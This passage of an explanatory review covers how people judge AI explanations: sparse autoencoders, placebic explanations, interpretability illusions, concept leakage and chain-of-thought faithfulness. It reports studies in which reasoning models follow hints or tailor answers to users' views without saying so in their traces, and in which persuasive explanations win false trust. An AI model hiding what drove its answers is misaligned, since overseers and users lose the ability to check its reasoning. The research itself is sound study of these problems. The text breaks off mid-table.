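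A separate experiment with artificial data is harder to dismiss. Korznikov and colleagues generated the data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7% to 9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of sparse autoencoders themselves.

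Retraining an autoencoder on the same data can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random numbers that training started from. In one case, with about 131,000 features, only 30% were common to the different runs. They suggest treating the features as a useful way to divide up the model's activity, rather than as a complete list of what the model uses. People shown one run's features might give high ratings to descriptions that another run would not have produced.

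### Reasons without content

Some explanations are true but uninformative. The lender could write, "We refused your application because it did not meet our criteria for approval." This sounds like a reason, but it would fit every refusal the lender made. Researchers call such a statement a placebic explanation, after the placebo. The term comes from a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people would accept uninformative excuses for small inconveniences.

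Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested placebic explanations on online workers solving chess puzzles. The puzzles involved forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, in which a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one. When a worker made a mistake during practice, an AI assistant recommended the best move. One group got no explanation, another got placebic ones such as "This move is the most advantageous," and a third got what the researchers call actionable explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then solved test puzzles without help.

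The score for each puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds). On the test puzzles, the group given actionable explanations averaged 0.129 and the group given placebic explanations averaged 0.102, a statistically significant difference. A correct two-move solution would earn those scores if it took 30 seconds and 48 seconds, respectively. People without explanations averaged 0.110, which was not significantly different from the actionable group's average. The researchers had excluded 163 of the 371 attempts at test puzzles because they were incomplete, took too long or contained more than ten mistakes, so the averages cover only the more serious attempts.

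The three groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice or the assistant, or in how much they thought the explanations helped. Shymanski and colleagues had expected people to prefer placebic explanations to none, but the results did not support this, perhaps because the screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared, which may have annoyed people. With only about 30 people in each group, the study could also have been too small to detect a modest difference.

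In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), the same researchers describe a later experiment with a different task and different participants. They divided 189 people equally among the same three conditions. Participants chose the ages at which invented Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Starting later means higher payments for fewer years. A placebic explanation might be that claiming at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run. An actionable one might be that the person had a long lifespan and should therefore claim later to increase the monthly payments.

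| Explanations during practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 years |
| Placebic | 3.05 years |
| Actionable | 2.52 years |

The actionable group made significantly smaller errors than the placebic group, but not significantly smaller errors than people who were given no explanations. It also earned significantly larger bonuses for accurate answers than both of these groups.

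This time the researchers also tested whether ratings were close enough to count as equal. Satisfaction with the assistant was the same for placebic and actionable explanations to within half a point on a seven-point scale. This is better evidence than the chess result, since failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. Ratings of how much the explanations helped were neither clearly different nor clearly equal, so people may have had some sense that the placebic ones were empty. Satisfaction with the practice was again not significantly higher with placebic explanations than with none. People who made smaller errors in the test were more satisfied with the practice, so their ratings may partly reflect how well they thought they had done.

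Researchers wrote the explanations in both experiments. The Social Security explanations reflected the calculator that supplied the right answers. But the chess explanations described the position on the board, and a chess program could choose a move without using the concept of a fork. Better puzzle scores therefore show that people learned some chess, but not necessarily how the program worked.

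Placebic explanations may also fail to convince people if they look wrong. Shymanski and colleagues cite an earlier study in which explanations that went against people's expectations made an AI seem less accurate. A placebic explanation avoids this risk by being too vague to contradict what people expect. People can recognize one because it fits other cases equally well, so it can't help them predict which application the lender will refuse next.

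### Patterns that hold only for the examples shown

An explanation can also be specific, informative and right about every example people see, yet wrong about the model. Suppose the researcher takes all the examples for a study from the lender's branch in a university town, where the refused applicants are all under 25 because young people tend to have new accounts. The explanation "The model refuses people under 25 who have used most of their card limit" would fit every example, and volunteers could check this themselves. But the model uses the age of the account, not the age of the person, so in another town it would refuse a 50-year-old who had recently opened a first account.

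Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this problem in an early language model. To learn what individual neurons in BERT's last layer responded to, they looked for the sentences that activated each one most strongly. For neuron 221, each collection of text they searched suggested a clear explanation, but the explanations were unrelated. In questions from the website Quora, the neuron responded to questions about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, it seemed to respond to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that began with a date. In sentences from novels, the top examples described people pulling out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

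To find out how common this was, the researchers looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained a neuron's top sentences or a random selection. Two people examined each set, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets, so most of the patterns were real. But neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across four collections of text. Random combinations of neurons also produced patterns just as often as single neurons did (82%), so finding a pattern is poor evidence that a neuron has a meaning of its own.

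Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. First, each collection covers only a narrow part of the language, and BERT represents the collections so differently that a simple program could tell them apart. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences that activate a neuron most may resemble one another because they are neighbours, regardless of what the neuron does. Third, some people see patterns more readily than others. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets.

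Some meanings did carry over between collections. For about 2% of the neuron-word pairs the researchers checked, the word's frequency steadily rose or steadily fell in all four collections as the neuron's activation increased. Chance would produce a steady trend in one collection about 1.7% of the time and in all four almost never. But a reader who sees only the top ten sentences from one collection can't tell which relationships hold across collections and which hold only in that one.

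Later researchers have used the phrase "interpretability illusion" for other problems, and some have disputed it. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) applies it to simplified versions of a model, which can give a misleading impression of how the original will behave on new kinds of data. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) shows that even intuitive, desirable explanations can count as illusions under a more technical definition, which concerns attempts to find and edit the part of a model that holds a given piece of information. This objection does not affect the BERT results, which rest on a simpler check that anyone can repeat by looking at more than one collection of text.

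### Labels that do not match what the model encodes

Some models have internal parts with readable names. For example, a concept bottleneck model that identifies birds first estimates concepts that people have chosen, such as whether the bird has black wings, and then uses those estimates to predict the species. The estimates are meant to let a reader follow the model's reasoning, but the number for "black wings" may also carry other information that helps the model get the right answer, which researchers call leakage.

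*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. One of its concepts is the tumour's grade, or how aggressive it looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts. If the model can detect signs of spread, it may learn to store them in the number for grade. If a doctor then corrected the grade, the recommended treatment could change for reasons unrelated to grade.

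They also use a simple task with two concepts, where the right answer is "yes" if at least one is present. Suppose the model gives the first concept a value of 0.1 when both are absent and 0.4 when only the second is present. Both values are below 0.5, so a reader would correctly conclude that the first concept is absent. But the rest of the model can get the answer from the difference between 0.1 and 0.4, without using the value for the second concept.

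Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If each concept in the example is independently present half the time, the answer is "yes" three-quarters of the time, and the uncertainty about it is 0.81 bits. Knowing whether the first concept is really present removes 0.31 bits of this. If the answer can be determined completely from the model's number for the first concept, knowing that number removes all 0.81 bits, and the extra 0.5 bits are leakage. Scores based on this idea predicted well how models behaved when people corrected their concepts.

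*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage can be hard to notice because it does not make the model less accurate. One sign of leakage is that the model can predict the answer well from concepts that should be almost irrelevant. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses another sign, which is accuracy higher than the true concepts allow. If the true concepts allow at most 80% accuracy and the model reaches 90%, the other ten points must come from other information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concepts and checks whether accuracy drops to the level of guessing, as it should if the model relies on what the concepts mean. By this test, a type of model that gets its concepts without human labelling leaked strongly.

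Some leakage may be worth having. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete in practice. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly unless the missing information reaches it some other way. On this view, a model should be judged mainly by whether correcting its concepts improves its answers, and a leaky model can pass that test with the right training.

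This is a good argument for using such models, but a weaker one for trusting their explanations. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list can fully explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks. But a model that used only the listed concepts would at least show the reader everything its final step used, even if its answers were worse. With a leaky model, the reader sees "grade 2" and doesn't know that the number also records whether the cancer has spread.

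Labels can be pictures as well as words. A prototype network called ProtoPNet compares parts of a new image with parts of training images and presents the matches as its reasons, for example that this bird's head looks like that one. But the network measures similarity with its own internal numbers, and *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) points out that two images can be close by that measure without sharing any feature a person would recognise. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) had people judge 1,156 pairs of image parts that various networks had matched. Some pairs looked nothing alike, and most of the newer networks produced less convincing matches than ProtoPNet.

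People can spot a match that looks wrong, but one that looks right may still mislead them. If two birds' heads have the same colour and shape, the picture does not show which of these the network used. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of the field, raises this problem and suggests changing one property at a time, such as the colour, to see whether the network still finds a match. A viewer who assumed that the shape mattered could use this test to check.

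### Explanations chosen because people liked them

Choosing explanations by popularity can filter out any faithful ones. Adebayo and colleagues observed that visual appeal had often guided the development of heatmap methods. For example, Yona and Greenfeld, who defended Guided Backpropagation against the randomisation test, say that its heatmaps look more appealing than plain gradient maps but that there is no clear sense in which they are better.

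Suppose a lender has 1,000 candidate explanations, and 20% of them are faithful. People approve 40% of the faithful ones and 60% of the unfaithful ones, perhaps because unfaithful explanations more often match what people expect, such as "Your income is too low."

| | Candidates | Approval rate | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| Unfaithful | 800 | 60% | 480 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 560 |

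Only 80 of the 560 approved explanations are faithful, or about 14%. The lender would have done better to pick at random, since 20% of all the explanations are faithful. Selection multiplies the odds that an explanation is faithful by the ratio of the approval rates, 40/60, which lowers them from 1:4 to 1:6. If the approval rates had been equal, the faithful share would have stayed at 20%. If they had been reversed, it would have risen to about 27%.

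Asking more people makes this worse, because a majority vote repeats a shared mistake more reliably than one person does. Suppose that 11 people judge each explanation independently, each with the same approval rates as before, and the lender keeps the explanations that a majority approves. A faithful explanation then has about a 25% chance of being kept, and an unfaithful one about a 75% chance. Only about 8% of those kept are faithful.

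The approval rates in this example are invented, and the real ones may be closer together. In Kazmierczak and colleagues' data, people's ratings of heatmaps were almost unrelated to faithfulness, so choosing the highest-rated heatmaps would have left the share of faithful ones about the same. The danger is greater when a program produces new explanations to suit people's tastes, as in the same researchers' experiment with RISE, or when developers reward a language model for persuasive reasoning traces. People can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

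A lender can notice the problem only if it measures the faithfulness of some explanations that people rejected, as well as those they approved. In the example, 120 of the 440 rejected explanations, or about 27%, are faithful, which is nearly twice the share among the approved ones.

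## Judging the written reasoning of language models

A language model produces each word of its reasoning trace through a large calculation that never appears in the text. Readers can easily mistake the trace for a record of that calculation because it is fluent and written in the first person, with remarks such as "Okay, let's see" and "Let me do that math" that would report thoughts if a person made them. The words do affect later calculation, because each one becomes part of the input for the next, and models solve more problems when they write traces. But a sentence's effect may have little to do with what it means to a reader.

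*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes how developers reward reasoning models largely for traces that end in the right answer. Methods for giving feedback on individual steps exist, but these training recipes leave them out, so a trace with a mistake in the middle can earn the same reward as a sound one. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that models learn to write coherent, helpful text and tend to agree with their users, which makes the models' accounts of themselves more convincing.

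Suppose the lender replaces its old model with a language model, which writes this about the applicant: "Her income is on the low side. She has used 85% of her card limit, and her oldest account is only two years old. I should refuse." A reader sees three reasons, but can't tell from the text whether the model would have refused her without the sentence about income, or whether something else in the file, such as a branch manager's note recommending refusal, determined the decision.

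### Hints that the trace leaves out

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested for influences like the manager's note. They added a hint to a question, such as that an expert thinks the answer is B, and checked whether the model switched to B. If it did, they looked for the hint in its written reasoning. Models often followed hints without mentioning them.

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to models trained to write long traces. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both rates were lower on harder questions. Brevity does not explain the omissions, because according to Anthropic, which makes Claude, the traces that left out the hint were substantially longer than those that included it.

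The latest results cover much newer models. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with openly available weights, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They gave each model evidence of a user's opinions and asked it about a related issue, such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The evidence was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. It appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as if an AI agent had searched the user's inbox.

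The researchers then took the answers that matched the user's views and counted how often the model had written in its trace that it would tailor its answer. This is stricter than looking for a mention of the evidence, since a model can mention an email without indicating that it will act on it. All 15 models stated the intention less often when the evidence came from a tool than when the same wording appeared in the user's message. They also stated it less often when the evidence was raw material. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. There was a related gap in how often models followed the user's views without stating it. Instructing models to name every source and its effect on the answer narrowed this second gap for seven models but widened it for four.

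Coincidence may explain some of the difference. Each issue had two sides, so an answer could match the user's views by chance, and a trace that didn't mention tailoring would then be accurate. The researchers reduced this problem by using only cases in which the model was noncommittal without the evidence. But answers matched the user's views less often when the evidence was raw material from a tool (43%) than when it was a plain summary in the message (58%). If evidence from tools had less influence, coincidences would make up more of the matches. This could account for part of OLMo's large gap, since its answers seldom matched the user's views when the evidence came from a tool.

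The measured rates also depend heavily on the method. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that DeepSeek R1 acknowledged hints in 95.5% of its traces, compared with 39% in the earlier study, but the two studies used different questions, hints and classification methods. Within *Lie to Me*, the overall rate across models was 69.7% with one automatic classifier and 82.6% with another. Young (2026) applied three classifiers to 10,276 traces from 12 models and concluded that faithfulness, measured this way, is not an objective property of a model. A single percentage is therefore hard to interpret, but comparisons that use the same classifier throughout, such as Gema and colleagues', are more informative.

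Readers who see only the final answer learn even less. In *Lie to Me*, the model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its traces but in none of its final answers.

An omission doesn't prove that the rest of the trace is invented. *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that sentences in a trace usually help the model reach its answer, and that mentioning a hint may not help even if the hint nudges the reasoning. For example, the manager's note could lead the lender's model to give more weight to card use. A trace that discussed only card use would then be incomplete but not invented. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint tests overstate how unfaithful traces are.

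### Measuring the importance of one step

Hint tests look for what is missing from a trace. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, instead measured the effect of each step that is present. They define a step's importance as

P(same final answer, continuing after the step) − P(same final answer, continuing from just before it)

To estimate these probabilities, they cut off the trace at each point, had the model finish it 50 times, and calculated the share of attempts that ended in the original answer.

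Their main example comes from a competition geometry problem. The model first wrote, "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup." Later it wrote, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." A reader would probably consider these two self-checks about equally useful. The first had no effect on the probability of reaching the final answer, but the second exposed a sign error in the position of one point and raised the probability from about 52% (26 of 50 attempts) to about 94% (47 of 50).

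An estimate near 50% from 50 attempts has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so many small changes between steps are noise. The researchers therefore looked for changes that lasted several steps. They called a step consequential if it was at least 95% likely to have changed the probability by more than 10 points. In their main tests, about 2% of steps met this threshold.

A step can be essential and still have no measured importance. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a logical expression. The model may need to work out one part of the expression, but if it would have done so on every attempt, writing that step doesn't change the probability of the answer. The measure identifies the points at which the outcome was still open and the model's next words settled it.

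Applied to hints, the measure shows that a trace can mention an influence even though the reasoning that follows makes no measurable difference to the answer. The researchers gave a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which online readers had strongly agreed that the author was in the wrong. A hint suggested the opposite. The model gave the suggested answer 95% of the time with the hint and 37% without it. At least one consequential step appeared in 58% of traces without the hint, but in only 15% with it. In most cases, then, the hint had settled the answer before the reasoning began. Such a trace would still pass the usual test if it mentioned the hint.

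The researchers next tested whether a step's importance can be judged from the text. Four Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters read traces and rated each step from −1 to 1. Other studies also used language models to rate the quality of explanations, but here the ratings could be checked against a measurement. The larger models did better than chance, but on the main test even the best scored only about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements.

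Du and colleagues also trained critics by further training the same four models on the measured probabilities. For the 0.5% of steps that the stronger critics ranked as most important, the table gives the share that were consequential. About 2% of randomly picked steps would have been consequential.

| Traces ending in | Held-out traces from the training datasets | Traces from a new dataset | Rough limit set by noise |
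|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer | 55–60% | 55–72% | 61–62% |
| A right answer | 8–16% | 18–29% | 72% and 56% |

For wrong answers, the critics' most confident choices were about as good as the measurements allowed. This may overstate their understanding, because the model often produced a wrong answer abruptly at the end, so a critic could do well by flagging the final step. For right answers, the critics missed most of the turning points, and larger critics were hardly better than small ones. The text may contain little information about which steps mattered.

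No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show how well a human reader would do. People might notice something the Qwen models missed, or they might do worse than the critics, which were trained on thousands of measured steps.

### What people think a sentence depends on

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked 80 people with at least a bachelor's degree a related question about traces that DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for simple school maths problems. Participants saw a trace up to a marked sentence and had to pick which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would make the model write something different in place of the marked one. The screen also showed how that different sentence would begin.

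The researchers found the right answers by experiment. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time, left everything else in place and had the model write the marked sentence again, with no randomness in its choice of words. Another language model then scored how similar the new sentence was to the old one. The researchers included only cases where the two sentences clearly matched or clearly differed.

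People were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Education, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference. Pooling people's answers helped somewhat, as the most popular choice was right on 40% of the questions. But the most popular choice was no more accurate on the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, so agreement between readers was a poor sign that they had understood the trace.

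One question shows why the test is so hard. A boy called James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because deleting this filler sentence led the model to begin its next sentence differently. A reader might naturally choose the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint, but deleting it probably changed nothing because the problem itself contains the same number.

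Levy and colleagues conclude that people interpret traces in a fundamentally different way from how models use them. Their results support this for the order in which a model writes things down, but are weaker evidence that people misunderstand why it gives its final answer. The models solved all these problems correctly, and a model could start its next sentence differently and still reach the same total. The filler sentence in the sprint problem would probably have no importance by Du and colleagues' measure. Scores also varied by model, with people getting 38% on R1's traces but only 21% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing.

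### Traces that people find easy to follow

Developers also use traces to train other models. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked whether the traces that work best for training are also the ones people find most interpretable. They used questions about events that happened at the same time, and each question came with a short passage that supplied the facts. They compared four kinds of trace: R1's own traces, GPT-4o-mini's summaries of them, GPT-4o-mini's explanations based on them, and correct reasoning that an algorithm assembled from the relevant facts.

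They trained four small models on each kind. R1's traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases. The researchers then recruited 25 people for each kind of trace, 100 in all, and had each person rate five examples on a five-point scale. These are some of the scores:

| Statement or question | R1's traces | Summaries | Explanations | Algorithm's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
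| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| It fits the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| How mentally demanding was it? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The traces that worked best as training material were the hardest to read. This is good evidence that a trace can be useful to a model without being clear to people, though the effect may depend on R1's wordy style.

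Bhambri and colleagues label the statements about gaps and facts as measures of faithfulness, but neither measures whether the trace reflects what drove the model's answer, which is the usual meaning of the term. The algorithm's reasoning scored highest on both statements, even though no language model had produced it. It also scored 4.86 on a statement that the reasoning had helped the reader understand why the model reached its conclusion. Participants apparently judged the text to be a good reason for the answer and assumed that it was the model's reason.

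Better presentation can help readers check an argument, but it doesn't solve this problem. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had language models divide their reasoning into short, self-contained steps with labels such as "goal" and "premise." Users could click on a step to highlight the earlier ones it referred to. They could also correct a mistake and have the model continue from there. People rated this format as more useful and easier to use than an ordinary trace, and the models solved maths problems equally well in either format. But the model writes the links, which indicate which steps belong together in the argument. A researcher would still have to delete or resample steps to find out whether the model's output depends on them in the same way.

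### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Most people read an explanation to decide whether to accept an answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied this with maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew the basics but would rarely be able to solve them. Each person saw eight of R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly.

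Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, R1's trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, and arguments both for and against it. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments. The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
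|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues write that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust, but by their own definition false trust was highest when people saw no explanation. The full trace mainly led people to accept more right answers and had almost no effect on how many wrong ones they accepted. Only the one-sided argument led people to accept more wrong answers. People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, but they judged the same share of answers correctly overall as people who saw the full trace (60.4%). Each acceptance rate for wrong answers is based on only about 100 judgments, so even the seven-point difference between seeing both sides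 and seeing no explanation could be due to chance.

After judging each answer, people said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached it. They accepted 87% of answers when they found the explanation helpful and 36% when they didn't. The paper's figures imply that people caught about 16% of the wrong answers when they found the explanation helpful and about 78% when they didn't. When they found it unhelpful, they also rejected nearly half of the right answers, but they were still more accurate overall (67% against 56%).

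When the explanation gave arguments for and against the answer, readers who found it helpful caught about 55% of wrong answers. Apparently, they could value it without taking it as a reason to accept the answer.

These comparisons don't prove that being convinced caused the mistakes. People rated the trace after judging the answer, so those who had already accepted an answer may have been more likely to call the trace helpful. Either way, a high rating was a sign that the reader may have accepted a wrong answer. If a developer kept only the traces that people found helpful, readers of those traces would miss most of the wrong answers.

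Here, too, people misjudged where an explanation had come from. They said 83% of the time that the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the traces. Yet the traces were at least part of the process that produced the answers, while a different model had written the arguments afterwards. Unlike placebic explanations, these arguments had specific content, but they made a case for the answer rather than describing how R1 found it.

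The arguments on both sides may have been the most useful text in the study, even though they didn't describe R1's computation either. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend using language models this way, to supply arguments that people can weigh for themselves. A doctor, for example, could read a model's evidence for and against a diagnosis without assuming that it shows how the model works.

### How much explanations help with prediction

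*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* provides the best evidence that a model's account of itself has some value, though the results so far might suggest it has none. The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on cases from seven datasets covering subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. A model gave an answer about one case and explained it. A second model, the predictor, saw that answer and predicted what the first would answer in a related case, once without the explanation and once with it.

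The related cases came from the same datasets and differed from the original in at most two features, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. They were therefore realistic, and close enough for the stated reasons to be relevant. Simulatability gain is the improvement in the predictor's accuracy:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Dividing this by the largest possible improvement gives the normalised gain:

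normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without it)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the normalised gain is 30%. The predictor sees the original answer both times, so the gain excludes any accuracy that comes from the answer alone.

Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and normalised gains of 11% to 36.5%. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces in place of the explanations written for users. Some of the remaining errors were due to the models rather than the explanations, because some models gave different answers to the same question on different runs. Qwen3-32B had a normalised gain of 35.6%, but even a predictor that knew its most common answer to every question would have reached only 77.8%.

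Any sensible explanation might help, whether or not it came from the model in question. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is some evidence that models have information about themselves that an outsider lacks, contrary to Herrewijnen and colleagues' argument that models have no access to the process behind their answers. But between 88% and 95% of the benefit remained, so most of it seems to come from reasons that many models would give for the same answer.

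Some explanations were highly misleading, which the researchers define as leading all five of the predictors they used to the wrong prediction. The rate was about 15% for the smallest Qwen model and 13% for the smallest Gemma model, and ranged from 5.8% to 8.8% for the listed GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models. In predictions about income, changing a person's education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, but changing their race or sex did not. The researchers suggest that models have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts, rather than mainly concealing prejudice.

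All the predictors were language models, so the experiment shows that the explanations contain useful information, but not that people would use it. The gains ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

### Why both sets of findings can be true

The critical studies and the positive one measured different things. Du and colleagues asked which step settled the answer, and Levy and colleagues asked which sentence changed the next one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested whether the explanation as a whole helps to predict other answers. If the lender's language model would refuse the applicant however it continued its trace, no sentence in the trace would have any measured importance. But if the model does refuse people with high card use and new accounts, a trace that mentions both facts would still help a reader predict the model's next decision.

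Hint tests also focus on unusual situations. A model that leaves out the branch manager's note might still give informative explanations for applications that come without one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested ordinary cases, in which models had no obvious reason to misreport anything, and its researchers say the results may not apply to models that are trying to hide their reasoning. They also expect hint tests to become less useful as models learn to ignore hints. Gema and colleagues' results suggest that models have not yet learned to do so, at least when the hint is evidence of a user's opinions.

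Explanations can also help on average while misleading people in particular cases. Suppose a predictor is right about 700 of 1,000 related cases without explanations and 790 with them. The 210 remaining errors could easily include 70 cases (7%, the typical rate for the larger models) in which the explanation misled every predictor. A researcher studying how a model generally behaves would still gain a lot from reading its explanations, but an applicant trying to understand a single decision could be misled, because hers may be one of the 70.

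The wording may give her no clue. In one of the moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It drove straight on and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The explanation is clear, and many people would find it reasonable. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 swerved, contrary to that principle.

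## Testing human judgements against the model's behaviour

The problem with GPT-5.2's explanation of the driving dilemma became apparent only when the researchers changed the dilemma and ran the model again. A study of people's judgements can use the same check by asking people to predict what the model will do (forward simulation), as well as asking what they prefer. If people predict better with an explanation than without it, and nothing else accounts for the improvement, they have learned something about the model.

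### Choosing what people will predict

An explanation can help with one prediction and be useless for another, so the researcher has to choose in advance which behaviour to test. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) separates forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output, from counterfactual simulation, in which they change an input to get a different output. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) tested 173 crowdworkers on both. They guessed a model's answers about texts, then edited the texts to lower its confidence. No explanation made the guesses more accurate, but general cues about the language model BERT, taken from a simpler model that imitated it, helped with the editing. The share of test examples on which people changed BERT's answer was about 19 percentage points higher with these cues than without explanations.

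A test of whether people understand a model must score their answers against the model's output, even where the model is wrong. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead scored people on whether they correctly identified texts as written by a person or an AI. That is a good test of whether explanations help people do the task, but someone could pass it without understanding the model.

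The choice of cases also affects participants' scores. If a lender's model refuses 80% of applications, a participant who always answers "refuse" will be right 80% of the time. Using equal numbers of refusals and approvals reduces that to 50%. If the model is usually correct, participants can also score well by working out the correct decision themselves. In one experiment, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* therefore used a set of photographs, half of which the model had misidentified.

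### Measuring prediction without the explanation

People can learn a lot about a model just by seeing examples of what it does. The comparison group should therefore see the same examples and outputs as everyone else, without the explanations, as in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). The difference in accuracy between the groups is the simulatability gain, which *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also uses for language models' explanations. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* uses a ratio instead:

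utility = accuracy with the explanation / accuracy without it

The 1,150 participants studied an image classifier's answers over three sessions and predicted its answers to new images. In one experiment, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. People correctly predicted 61.6% of its answers without explanations and 82.5% after studying GradCAM heatmaps, a utility (the second figure divided by the first) of 1.34. In another experiment, which used photographs that the model often misidentified, the figures were 59.9% and 53.7%, a utility of 0.90. GradCAM ranked first of six methods in the husky experiment and last in the other.

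Participants in that study saw explanations only while they were learning. An explanation shown during the test may give away the answer, as "your income is too low" does. Each person also took part in only one condition. If everyone had first predicted without explanations and then with them, practice alone could have produced an improvement.

### Adding explanations that should not work

People shown an explanation may score better than the comparison group without having learned anything about this lender. The extra reading may make them look harder at each case, or the explanation may teach them only about lending in general. The researcher can check for this by giving other participants a substitute for the real explanation.

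| Substitute | In the loan example | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Random explanation | Two facts picked at random from the application | Extra attention to the case |
| Explanation from another model | The reasons a different lender's model had for the same decision | General knowledge about lending |
| Placebic explanation | "The application did not meet our criteria" | The effect of being given any reason at all |

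*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends including a group given no explanations and, when comparing methods, one given other explanations, such as random ones. These other explanations have to be as well presented as the ones being tested. Suh and colleagues found papers that had asked people to choose between an explanation from the researchers' own method and one with grammatical errors or obvious flaws in its logic, which shows very little about the method even if people prefer it.

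*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) describes an experiment with several of these controls. The 1,058 participants guessed people's ages from photographs, most with the help of a model's prediction. Some also saw a heatmap from that model. Others saw one from a second model, trained on pictures whose background brightness depended on the person's age, or a random heatmap that avoided the face.

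| What participants saw | Average error in years | Rating of the explanation, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | |
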